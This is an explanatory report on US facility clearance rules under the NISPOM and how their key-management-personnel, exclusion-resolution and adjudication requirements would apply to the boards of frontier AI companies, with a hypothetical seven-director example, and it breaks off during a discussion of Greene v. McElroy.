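# Key management personnel clearance rules and the boards of AI companies

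## Facility clearances and company boards: the background

In the United States, a private company may see the government's classified information only if it holds a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that the company is eligible for access up to a stated level. Despite its name, the clearance applies to a legal entity rather than a building. The rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), a federal regulation that binds every contractor with that access. Its purpose, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), is to protect classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop.

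Besides physical security, the rule requires some of the company's leaders to hold clearances of their own and the board to formally exclude others who could influence the classified work. It therefore also determines which leaders may know what the company is doing. This may not bother anyone at many defense contractors, but it is harder for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because some of them give a nonprofit, a group of trustees or a founder final authority. If those people could not learn what the company was doing for the government, they would be less able to use that authority effectively. The questions are whether the rule would really exclude them and how much that would weaken their authority.

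### Classified information and who may see it

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. First, the decision must come from the President, the Vice President, an agency head or an official who holds the power by written delegation. Second, the information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. Third, it must concern one of eight listed subjects, which include military plans, intelligence sources and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Fourth, the official must conclude that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

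The classification level depends on the damage expected from a leak. Information is Confidential if a leak would cause damage, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower, and one in significant doubt about whether to classify at all must leave the information unclassified.

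An individual needs a personnel clearance to access classified information. This clearance is the government's determination that the person is eligible for access at a given level. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, an authorized person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know," meaning that someone who already holds the information has determined that the recipient requires it for work on a classified contract or program. A director with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read about all of the company's work at that level.

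Nobody can apply for a personnel clearance on their own. The employing contractor has to start the process, and can do so only for its own staff, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it. The sponsor can do this at any stage of a contract or agreement when the company needs access to classified information, including bidding.

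The need for a facility clearance has to be genuine. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns in its *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) that a contract does not qualify if it merely calls for background checks on staff or entry to a restricted building. A lab could not get a facility clearance only to reassure customers about its security. The regulation also forbids contractors from using their facility clearance in advertising, although they may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a company's silence about whether it has a facility clearance.

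DCSA, part of the Defense Department, processes facility clearances for most government contractors (McAllister, Friedman and colleagues, 2023, *DCSA Updates Facility Security Clearance Package Submission Procedures*). Fletcher describes the process in a law firm's primer for new contractors. The sponsor sends DCSA a request explaining why the company needs access. If DCSA accepts it, the company has about 20 days to submit its corporate records, an organization chart, and an ownership chain that names every shareholder with 5% or more. The company also fills in a questionnaire on foreign ownership, control or influence. If DCSA finds such influence, it withholds the clearance until the company agrees to measures to contain it. The process typically takes three to six months, and foreign influence can add six months to a year.

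The same package includes a list of the company's key management personnel: the officers, board directors, owners and others who can influence its management or its classified work. Officials use the company's legal documents to determine which people on the list need clearances, according to a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency briefing. Three posts always require one: the senior management official, usually the chief executive; the facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified information; and the insider threat official, who runs the program against harm by the company's own people. For the others on the list, and for any parent company, officials choose between clearance and exclusion.

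A company can always decline classified work, but to keep a facility clearance it must continue to qualify. It must report changes in its ownership and key management personnel to DCSA, including the arrival of a new chair or controlling owner. The Code of Federal Regulations provides two main sanctions. If officials invalidate a clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees. If they revoke it, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

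### Boards, officers and owners

The board of directors has final authority over a corporation's management. Its members vote on the largest matters, such as who runs the company and whether to sell it. An individual director has one vote and, ordinarily, access to the company's records, but cannot give orders to staff. The chair presides over the board's meetings and usually shapes the agenda. Some chairs are also the chief executive, while others are outsiders who spend a few days a month on the job. The board appoints and dismisses the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company from day to day. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose most of the directors, so it can eventually get its way without holding any office.

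Under the NISPOM's definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "governing board" can be a board of directors, managers or trustees, or an equivalent body. A "parent" is an entity that owns a majority of another entity's voting securities, meaning securities that carry a vote for directors. An investor who supplied most of a company's capital in exchange for nonvoting shares would therefore not be its parent.

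Three legal forms recur among frontier labs. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, so its directors must serve its stated mission. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to advance a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people.

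Directors need information to oversee a company. Suppose that a lab's chief executive holds a clearance and the company signs a contract to adapt a model for an intelligence agency. A director without a clearance can vote on the budget that pays for the work, but if the model's use is classified, the chief executive is not allowed to tell that director what it is, even if the director joined the board to object to certain uses. The director may still be able to read the contract, because a "classified contract" is any contract that requires classified access to perform, even if the document itself is unclassified. But the document might not explain what the model is for.

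### The ordinary trigger: classified work

A frontier lab would normally become subject to the rule as any other contractor does, by taking on work that requires access to classified information. The government wants more such work from AI companies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the heads of the defense and intelligence agencies 120 days from early June to revise their purchasing so that their staff could get the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

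An agency's use of a lab's model is weak evidence that the lab holds a clearance. Breaking Defense reported, in its coverage of the memorandum, that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But whether a company needs a clearance depends on what it and its employees can learn. An agency could run a vendor's model on its own classified network without anyone at the vendor seeing what goes in or comes out. If the vendor's engineers tuned the model on secret material or helped analysts with a secret task, however, the vendor would need a facility clearance.

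In 2026 the government also began to classify information about the labs' own products. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which the President signed on June 2, instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. By August the White House had finished the framework for this, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

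Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A few cleared employees might learn why officials consider a model dangerous, while the directors who have to approve its release could learn only that they consider it dangerous. This scenario is an inference, and the order does not require anyone at a lab to obtain a clearance. Classified information also might not be shared through an ordinary facility clearance. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate program for sharing it with operators of critical infrastructure, and eligibility for that program is not equivalent to a facility clearance.

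### The hypothetical trigger: protecting model weights

A frontier lab could also become subject to the rule if the government adopted the same requirements, or similar ones, to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It has not yet done so. The motive is plain, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that labs were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies.

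Information is not classified just because a foreign spy would value it, however. Weights might well fit the subject list in Executive Order 13526, as a technological matter relating to national security, and an official could presumably describe the damage that a theft would do. The obstacle is the order's condition about ownership and control, because a company that trains a model with its own money for its own customers has not produced the weights for the government, and the government does not own them.

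The NISPOM is even stricter about what a contractor creates outside a classified contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, such information is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, and if the government wholly or partly owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A lab's ordinary commercial weights meet neither condition. A copy the lab had trained further on an agency's secret documents might meet both, so it could be classified while the public model it came from stayed unclassified.

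One exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Department of Energy classify certain nuclear information even when private parties generated it without government involvement. The Act shows that Congress can extend secrecy to privately generated knowledge by statute. A statute would also be the natural route for model weights, since the general order on classification does not cover them.

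No public document from 2026 has changed this. As of July, the regulation is still based on Executive Order 13526 and contains the ownership condition. Executive Order 14409 does not classify weights, and under its terms agencies cannot treat the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the approach as voluntary and notes that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

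However, it is disputed whether the arrangement is voluntary. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to close off access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The legal tool was export control, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, a Russian-language report that draws on the news agency AFP. The government later relaxed the order, and Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1. By October the framework for early access was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. So officials can put heavy pressure on a lab without classifying anything. An export restriction governs who may receive a model, not whether a director may read the company's files.

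The June memorandum comes closest to the hypothetical. In it, the President directed agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help offered includes "assisting with personnel vetting" and technical support like that given to defense contractors. Such vetting is not a personnel clearance, and the public text has no provision about boards. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so outsiders cannot rule out that officials have gone further in secret. On the public record, the NISPOM still does not restrict whom a lab that takes no classified work can appoint to its board, or what the lab can show those directors.

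## What the rule says about officers and directors

The NISPOM covers a company's leaders in a few paragraphs. Most of them are in the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government's online text of the section on contractors' security duties. The others are in § 117.9, on whether a company is eligible for access at all. These paragraphs leave a lot to the "cognizant security agency", the department responsible for a contractor's security. For most companies that is the Defense Department, acting through DCSA. A board that wants to know which of its members need clearances will therefore need both the regulation and the guidance from DCSA and the Defense Department, which is stricter about the chair.

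### Three posts that always need a clearance

The senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official must each hold a personnel clearance at the level of the company's facility clearance. If the company has a Top Secret facility clearance, a chief executive with only a Secret clearance cannot serve as the senior management official. All three must be employees and, barring exceptional circumstances, US citizens. One employee can hold more than one of the posts.

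The senior management official must be an employee, so an outside director who chairs the board cannot fill the post, even if the bylaws give the chair more power than the chief executive.

The senior management official has the broadest duties of the three. This person appoints the other two in writing, must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations", and must base decisions on classified reporting about threats. The official is also accountable for the facility's management and operations and may not delegate that accountability to a subordinate.

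According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) 2021 handbook, a company cannot simply appoint someone as its senior management official, because government officials determine who holds that role from the company's governing documents. They also check board minutes, according to DCSA's *Senior Management Official*, a guidance sheet for contractors. So if a lab's chief executive could not get a clearance, the lab could not put forward a cleared vice president instead unless it actually gave the vice president ultimate authority over its operations.

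### Who else goes on the list

The company must also list other officials as key management personnel if they hold a majority stake or have enough authority. The authority test covers anyone with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" about how the company is managed or run, and anyone with such authority over the performance of classified contracts. A director who has no involvement with classified contracts still belongs on the list, because directors influence the company's general management. DCSA's handbook accordingly tells corporations to list every director and officer.

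A power can count as control even if it has never been used. *The Facility Clearance Process*, a DCSA briefing for contractors, describes governing documents as evidence of control "whether exercised or not". A person who could remove the chief executive but has never tried to has control in this sense.

The test is less clear about people outside the company, since it applies to "officials". A shareholder with no seat on the board is not obviously an official, and neither is someone who helps to choose the directors. The ownership part of the test must be meant to cover some owners, but its phrase "majority interest or stock" is badly drafted. A literal reading would include an official who owned a single share, though the more natural reading is a majority of either. These doubts may matter little in practice, because the government must concur with the list and can ask for a missing name.

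### Clearance or exclusion

For everyone else on the list, the DCSA representative assigned to the company decides between clearance and exclusion. Under DCSA's handbook, the company can make a preliminary judgment by comparing each person's powers with the criteria for exclusion. A company that wants to leave its directors uncleared can only propose it. A director also has no right to a clearance just because it would help with overseeing the company.

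The regulation doesn't list criteria for deciding whether to clear or exclude someone. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a manual for the officials who run the program, provides some. As amended in December 2021, it instructs DCSA, which it calls by its former name, to process anyone it finds to be exercising management authority over the facility, including shareholders. Officers and directors who need no access, and whose positions would not let them harm classified work, are to be excluded. Some people can also hold a clearance at a lower level than the company's.

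The default for an ordinary outside director is exclusion, so a company needs no special reason to leave one without a clearance.

(Anyone who goes looking for the exclusion procedure should start at § 117.7(c)(2). Two other passages of the regulation cite § 117.7(b)(5)(ii) for it, and no such subparagraph exists.)

### What the board promises

To exclude someone, the governing board passes a resolution and gives the agency a copy. The eCFR text prescribes the resolution's wording, which contains two different promises.

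One promise is that the named person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" the classified information disclosed to the company. The regulation defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, so the company has to keep the papers out of an excluded director's reach, even if the director would decline to read them.

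The other promise is that the person does not hold a position that would let them "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices "in the performance of classified contracts". This test depends on the power the position carries and not on the person's character, so an entirely loyal director can fail it and a director who dislikes military work can pass.

The board can promise that a person cannot do harm even if that person meets the listing test, because the promise covers only how the company performs classified contracts. The listing test covers influence over management in general. A director with one vote out of seven, for example, can influence the budget without being able to change how engineers handle a secret file.

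Exclusion works for one director but less well for several, because the board makes the promise about each person separately and directors exercise their power together. Suppose a company excludes five of its seven directors. None of the five can change the company's security practices alone, but together they can dismiss the chief executive. Section 117.7 has no provision for adding up excluded directors' votes. Officials could object under their general discretion, but the prescribed wording doesn't require them to consider the combined votes.

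The regulation does not define an adverse effect. On a narrow reading, it means interfering with the protection of secrets or with the work the company has contracted to do. On a broad reading, it could include voting against classified work on ethical grounds. The word "performance" favors the narrow reading, at least for a vote on whether to bid, since there is no contract to perform yet. A vote to abandon a contract halfway through is a harder case. Which reading officials adopt matters a great deal to a lab that appoints directors precisely so that they can stop certain uses of its models.

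Exclusion can also be partial. A second form of the resolution bars a person from, say, Top Secret information but still allows them access to Secret information. The board makes the same two promises, but only for the higher level.

Exclusion can also keep some unclassified information from a director. Each year the senior management official must certify that the other key management personnel have been briefed on the company's inspection of its own security. DCSA interprets this requirement as not covering people under an active exclusion resolution. The company may still brief them but does not have to, so an excluded director might not learn that the inspection found serious problems.

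### Temporary exclusion

Companies change their leaders faster than the government can investigate the new ones. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore allows someone whose post requires a clearance to be excluded temporarily while the government processes it, if the company's circumstances have changed, for example because it appointed a new chief executive. In the meantime, an employee who already has a clearance at the company's level must be able to carry out the newcomer's security responsibilities. The agency can limit how long the exclusion lasts, and the board again has to pass a resolution.

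That resolution includes the promise that the new chief executive will have no access to classified information, but omits the promise that they are not in a position to harm classified work, probably because it would be false. A new chief executive can affect that work, which is why the government wants to investigate them.

The no-access promise is awkward because the board has to declare that the new chief executive "will not require" classified information, although a senior management official is supposed to remain fully informed about the company's classified operations. The regulation addresses this conflict through the cleared stand-in. The declaration for someone who lacks only the higher level of clearance omits the words "will not require", so the board promises only that the person will not have the information and can be kept from it.

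Facility security officers and insider threat officials cannot be temporarily excluded, and a cleared employee must always hold each post. The difference makes sense because someone who cannot see classified information can still run most of a company but can hardly supervise the protection of that information.

### The same promises in other documents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's counterpart to § 117.7 is *§ 95.18 Key personnel* (1997). It requires clearances for only two posts, the senior management official and the facility security officer, and gives the chair no special treatment. The agency decides whether each of the other key officials needs an access authorization or can be excluded, and an exclusion resolution must include both promises. The structure is otherwise very close to the Defense Department's, so the two-part test clearly predates the 2021 regulation.

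The Defense Department's guidance is less consistent. Its manual for officials allows exclusion only for people who lack the power to do harm, but its model resolution omits that condition. The model in DCSA's handbook does address harm, but as a promise that the excluded people "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices. A board could honestly adopt that wording for a director who had the power to interfere but had agreed not to use it, even though the regulation would not allow that director to be excluded.

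| Text | No access | No power to harm classified work |
|---|---|---|
| NISPOM, ordinary exclusion (eCFR) | Yes | Yes, judged by the person's position |
| NISPOM, temporary exclusion (Code of Federal Regulations) | Yes | No |
| Manual for officials, model wording (Department of Defense) | Yes | No, though it is a condition for exclusion |
| 2021 handbook, model for directors and officers (Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency) | Yes | Only a promise about behavior |
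| Nuclear rule (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Yes | Yes, judged by the person's position |

A company that copied the handbook's model today would use weaker language than the regulation prescribes. The regulation should prevail because it is binding law and its table is labeled as the language to use.

### Parents and subsidiaries

When a company has a parent, the government considers the two separately. If officials decide the parent needs a facility clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise the parent can be excluded, since the prescribed resolution can name an entity as well as a person.

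Under the Department of Defense manual, a corporation must exclude its parent from access to classified information unless the parent has its own need for it. If the immediate parent is excluded, so is every company above it, unless one of them has an independent need. This spares a large group from having to obtain clearances for the leaders of several holding companies that do no classified work.

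To exclude a parent, both boards must act. The parent's board resolves that the parent will have no access to classified information and delegates authority to the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's board acknowledges this. How much authority the parent gives up depends on the template. In the manual's template, the parent gives up authority over protecting classified information. The handbook's form for corporations is much broader, giving the subsidiary full authority to act "completely independent" of the parent in everything that relates to performing classified contracts, including protecting the information. The handbook's form for an organization that owns part of an LLC covers only protection of the information.

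Neither version removes the parent's right to elect the subsidiary's directors, so a parent could comply with the delegation for years and then replace the board.

The handbook's form excludes the parent's officers and directors "as such", which seems to mean in their capacity as officers and directors of the parent. On that reading, someone who sat on both boards could still hold a clearance through the subsidiary, but could not share classified information with the parent's board. The excluded parent must still supply an organization chart, its own list of key management personnel and a questionnaire on foreign interests, and it must report changes that could affect the subsidiary's eligibility.

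All this applies only to majority owners. Officials must assess a smaller owner under the wider authority test, however much practical influence it has.

### Why the chair needs a clearance

The regulation does not mention the chair of the board. Under § 117.7 alone, officials may either clear the chair or allow the company to exclude them, as with any other director. But DCSA's handbook states that the chair "must always be cleared". If the position rotates, anyone who may hold it needs a clearance before taking over.

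For corporations, paragraph 4.8c(2) of the Department of Defense manual requires officials to clear the chair at the level of the facility clearance. If the bylaws rotate the position among the directors, officials must clear every director who could fill it, but the company can get its facility clearance as soon as the current chair is cleared.

DCSA's briefing cites paragraph 4.8c(2) for the chair's clearance requirement, then adds that a majority of the directors need clearances if the company has not appointed a chair. Paragraph 4.8c(2) does not contain that second requirement. It is sensible enough, because without a chair the board's power rests with whichever directors can form a majority. But it appears to be a DCSA practice with no stated source, and a company without a chair would have good reason to ask DCSA for the source.

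Only guidance requires the chair to be cleared, but this makes little difference to a company that wants a facility clearance next year. The regulation requires companies to meet the responsible agency's own requirements and to submit for investigation whichever key people the agency identifies, so a company that refused to submit its chair would be unlikely to get the clearance. But the Defense Department could drop the requirement by rewriting its manual, without amending the regulation. A company with an unusual board would also be asking for an exception to policy rather than a waiver of federal law.

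The reasons for singling out the chair are open to question. The handbook describes a typical chair as someone who hires the chief executive and settles deadlocked votes, but rarely gets involved in daily operations. Many chairs have no casting vote, however, and may have no more power over classified work than another director. In those cases, the requirement depends on the title.

The handbook is overdue for replacement. The March 2021 edition appeared a month after the regulation took effect, but it still cites the old manual's paragraph numbers. DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) nevertheless directs new applicants to the handbook for information on the process, so companies still rely on it.

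### Corporations, LLCs and universities

DCSA's handbook requires clearances for a corporation's chair and for its chief executive and president, who usually have the most authority over daily management. Other directors can typically be excluded. So can the secretary, the treasurer and most vice presidents, unless they need classified information for their work. Shareholders do not need clearances simply for owning shares, but those with significant control may.

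The rule is harder to apply to limited liability companies (LLCs) because their owners, called members, can arrange their management almost as they like. Some LLCs are run by their members and others by managers, who may form a board. The handbook calls it "extremely rare" for managers to have so little authority that they can be excluded, though this may vary when an LLC has several managers. The chair of a board of managers, or a manager with a majority interest, will almost certainly need a clearance. Members are in much the same position as shareholders, except that the Department of Defense manual also requires clearances for members who can sign contracts for the LLC.

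A director of a corporation is therefore likely to be excluded, whereas a manager with a similar role in an LLC is likely to need a clearance. When another organization manages the LLC, DCSA may struggle to tell whether the LLC qualifies, because the LLC's documents often do not show who is in charge.

A university's president needs a clearance, but the guidance on its board is inconsistent. The manual requires clearances for the chair and for every board member who could preside temporarily. If the board has delegated some of its duties to an executive committee, that committee's chair needs one too. The handbook is looser. Some or all of the board may be excluded, depending on the board's authority, although "a chairman or quorum may need to be cleared". Clearing a quorum instead of a chairman could mean clearing a dozen people at a large university.

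Neither document has a section on purpose trusts, or on nonprofits other than universities. A nonprofit corporation can presumably follow the guidance for corporations. For trusts, the regulation counts a board of trustees as a governing board, but this establishes only who would pass the resolutions. No published text specifies which trustees would need clearances. When the manual does not cover a company's structure, DCSA must consult the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security before processing the company.

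### How the rule developed

The government created the present program for contractors by executive order in 1993. For most of its history, the program had separate manuals for contractors and for the officials who supervise them. The current manual for officials replaced a 1985 industrial security regulation, and the requirement to clear the chair comes from this series of documents. The *FCL Orientation Handbook* of 2015, an earlier edition of DCSA's handbook, already had an appendix of model exclusion resolutions. A 2016 amendment to the contractors' manual added the insider threat program.

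The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the final rule of December 21, 2020, made the contractors' manual a federal regulation. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it.

*NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a note by the law firm Blank Rome, reports that most of the content carried over into the regulation. The most important change for company leaders is that senior management officials can no longer delegate responsibility for the security program to another employee. Blank Rome reported that DCSA was signaling that it would hold them accountable. Under DCSA's guidance sheet, a company with several cleared sites can still appoint a separate senior management official for a branch, but the one at the head office remains ultimately accountable.

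Under the old practice, a chief executive could obtain a clearance and leave the classified work to a security manager. Now the chief executive has to know about that work in some detail, but may be unable to discuss it with the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

As of July 2026, the online text of § 117.7 and § 117.9 showed no amendments. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) records an August 2021 amendment to the opening section on the regulation's purpose.

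A related Pentagon proposal from May 2026 could reach more companies, though it deals with foreign influence and not with clearances for directors. Contractors on unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million would have to disclose foreign ownership, control or influence and possibly take steps to contain it, according to Skadden's *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors* (2026). The proposal uses the NISPOM's definition of such influence. Contracts for commercial products and services would be covered only if a senior official found a security risk, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). About 37,740 entities could have to file disclosures, and a final rule was unlikely before late 2026 or 2027, according to K&L Gates' *Defense Contractors Face Expansion of National Security Disclosure and Mitigation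 Requirements* (2026). Under such a rule, an AI lab that sold the Pentagon only unclassified services might have to disclose its foreign investors.

### An example: seven directors and a 40% shareholder

Calder Systems is a hypothetical corporation that needs a Secret facility clearance to adapt its software for the Air Force. An American investment firm owns 40% of its voting shares, and no other shareholder has more than 5%. One employee, who is not a director, is both the facility security officer and the insider threat official and needs a Secret clearance. The rule would probably apply to the seven directors as follows.

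| Director | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, a retired American executive | Clearance | Guidance requires it for every chair |
| Chief executive | Clearance | Senior management official |
| Chief scientist | Clearance | Will work on the classified contract |
| Vice chair, an American lawyer | Clearance | Presides when the chair is absent |
| Partner in the investment firm, an American | Exclusion, unless the firm has special powers | Needs no access and has one vote |
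| Canadian professor | Exclusion | Only US citizens are eligible for an ordinary clearance |
| Retired American judge | Exclusion | Needs no access and has one vote |

All seven go on the list of key management personnel. Unlike the others' clearances, the chief scientist's depends on the work rather than the board seat. If the chief scientist moved to an unclassified project, the board could ask to exclude them instead.

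The professor's nationality does not disqualify Calder. Under the Department of Defense manual, a company with a foreign director can hold a facility clearance if the board formally denies that director access to classified information and the director is not in a position to harm classified work. The judge's exclusion is a choice that officials could reverse, but exclusion is the only option for the professor. If the board ever gave the professor a post with real power over the Air Force contract, Calder could neither get the professor cleared nor truthfully promise that the professor was not in a position to harm classified work.

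The investment firm is the difficult case. Its 40% stake does not make it a parent, so the procedure for excluded parents does not apply, but the stake may be enough to elect most of the board when the other shareholders are scattered. Officials would look at what the firm can do besides vote its shares. If it can do nothing else, it probably needs no clearance and little attention. If a shareholders' agreement lets it veto the budget or choose the chief executive, the partner begins to look like someone with management authority, and officials could require a clearance for the partner or ask Calder to change the agreement.

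If the firm were foreign, Calder would also have to deal with the rules on foreign influence. According to DCSA slides, a board resolution is enough when a foreign minority owner lacks control, and the power to appoint directors is an example of control. So if the firm had a right to appoint the partner to the board, Calder would probably need something stronger than a resolution.

Then the chair resigns from the board without notice. Calder must report the change to DCSA and name the replacement. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* also requires it to state whether the replacement has a clearance, has been excluded or has been temporarily excluded. The next steps depend on whom the six remaining directors choose.

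The vice chair is the easy choice, since the vice chair already has a clearance.

If they choose the judge as chair, the judge's exclusion resolution no longer fits, because DCSA treats the chair as a position that requires a clearance. The board replaces the resolution with a temporary exclusion, and Calder submits the judge for investigation. The chief executive, who has a clearance, can cover the chair's security responsibilities. Until the investigation ends, Calder's chair has no clearance, and the board has not promised that the chair lacks the power to harm classified work. The regulation permits this while the process lasts, subject to any limit that DCSA sets. If the government denied the judge a clearance, the temporary exclusion would lose its basis and Calder would need another chair.

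The professor could not take the chair on the same terms, because temporary exclusion is for people whose clearance is in progress and the professor is not eligible for a clearance. Section 117.7 itself does not bar a foreign chair whom the board can truthfully exclude, but Calder would have to persuade officials to depart from their guidance.

The directors could also leave the position empty and take turns running meetings. Under DCSA's briefing, a majority of the six directors would then need clearances. That requires four, and only the chief executive, the chief scientist and the vice chair have them, so either the judge or the investment firm's partner would have to apply.

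Calder would have had less time if the security officer had resigned instead. The officer held two posts that the company cannot give to someone still awaiting a clearance, so a cleared employee, such as the chief executive, would have had to take them over immediately.

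## How the government decides whether an executive can be cleared

Once officials decide that a chief executive or a chair needs a clearance, that person goes through the same process and must meet the same standard as any other contractor employee. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that standard from a 1995 executive order. After an investigation, the person's history must "affirmatively" indicate loyalty to the United States, honesty, reliability, discretion and sound judgment, among other traits. The burden is on the applicant, so officials can refuse a clearance because of an unresolved doubt, without showing that the executive would mishandle secrets.

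### Citizenship

Only US citizens are eligible for a personnel clearance, so a permanent resident does not qualify, even after decades in the United States. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country. A second nationality is not disqualifying in itself, although hiding it would be a serious problem.

The exception is a limited access authorization, which gives a noncitizen with rare expertise access to particular classified information. It covers information no higher than Secret, applies to a specific project, and excludes anything the United States would refuse to release to the person's country. A foreign scientist might use one to work on a contract, but it would be of little use to a foreign chief executive, who has to stay informed about all of the company's classified operations.

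Agencies can also share classified information outside the contractor program. According to the eCFR, the NISPOM does not limit an agency's authority to grant access to any individual it designates, although other executive orders set the conditions for that access. An agency could therefore brief an excluded director on a single subject, but the director could not demand the briefing and the company could not give it on the agency's behalf.

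### The questionnaire and the investigation

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Most questions go back seven or ten years. The foreign sections cover business ventures, investments and meetings with foreign officials, so a lab's chief executive who has raised money in the Gulf and hired researchers from a dozen countries will have much more to list than most applicants.

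DCSA investigators check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

The government continues to check executives after clearing them. Officials run automated record checks on clearance holders, and companies must report "adverse information" about them. The eCFR defines that term to include anything suggesting that a cleared employee may be less able to protect secrets. A facility security officer may therefore have to report the chief executive who appointed them.

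### What adjudicators weigh

Officials called adjudicators decide by applying the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which have been in force since 2017. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and others that can mitigate it. Adjudicators then consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. They must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

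Foreign ties are probably the most common difficulty for technology executives. The concern is that a foreign government could influence an executive by threatening their parents or offering the parents favors. Adjudicators look at which country is involved, how close the relationship is, and whether the executive's ties to the United States are strong enough that they can be expected to put U.S. interests first.

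Foreign business interests are easier to resolve because the executive can sell them. Adjudicators ask whether a holding is large enough to create a conflict of interest, which depends partly on the owner's wealth. A $2 million stake in a foreign start-up might be trivial to a billionaire but make up most of an engineer's savings.

A less familiar guideline covers outside activities, including paid or unpaid service for any foreign or domestic organization that analyzes or publishes material on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read literally, this covers many of the policy institutes from which an AI lab might recruit a director. Applicants must disclose such service, but it counts against them only if it could conflict with their security duties.

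Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, including recreational marijuana in states that permit it. Adjudicators can be more lenient about past use, depending on how long ago it happened and whether the applicant credibly intends to abstain. Elon Musk kept his clearance after smoking marijuana on a podcast in 2018. Guidance from 2021 also directs adjudicators to consider knowing, direct investments in marijuana businesses, which could affect a venture capitalist who has never used marijuana.

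Unpaid taxes, unexplained income, and debts that an applicant cannot or will not pay count against the applicant, but wealth does not if the applicant can explain where it came from. A founder who has borrowed heavily against company shares should be able to resolve the concern about debt by keeping up the payments.

Lying on the form is often worse than whatever the applicant was trying to hide. The government relies on clearance holders to report their own problems, and a deliberate omission undermines that reliance. An applicant who promptly corrects the answer before an investigator raises it has a decent defense. The government will normally turn down an applicant who refuses to answer relevant questions.

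None of the thirteen guidelines disqualifies a person for disagreeing with government policy. The allegiance guideline covers acts such as treason, sabotage and support for overthrowing the government by force. A director who would vote against every military contract could still get a clearance.

Suppose a lab's new chief executive is a naturalized citizen whose parents live in China. She owns a small part of a Shanghai start-up and took psilocybin at a party two years ago. She can sell the stake. The drug use was isolated, and she can sign a statement promising to abstain. But if she leaves the drug use off the form and a former colleague mentions it to an investigator, a minor concern becomes a major one. Even if she is completely honest, her parents' residence in China remains the hardest part of the case, and two careful adjudicators could disagree about it.

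### *Greene v. McElroy*

Adjudicators disagreed about whether to clear William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who was vice president and general manager of the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), a manufacturer with military contracts. In 1951 a security board tentatively decided to deny him access to classified information. Its concerns included his first wife's Communist sympathies and his own meetings with Soviet officials. Greene replied that he had met the officials to sell them the company's products, and other ERCO executives supported his account. In January 1952 a review board accepted his explanation and cleared him for Secret information.

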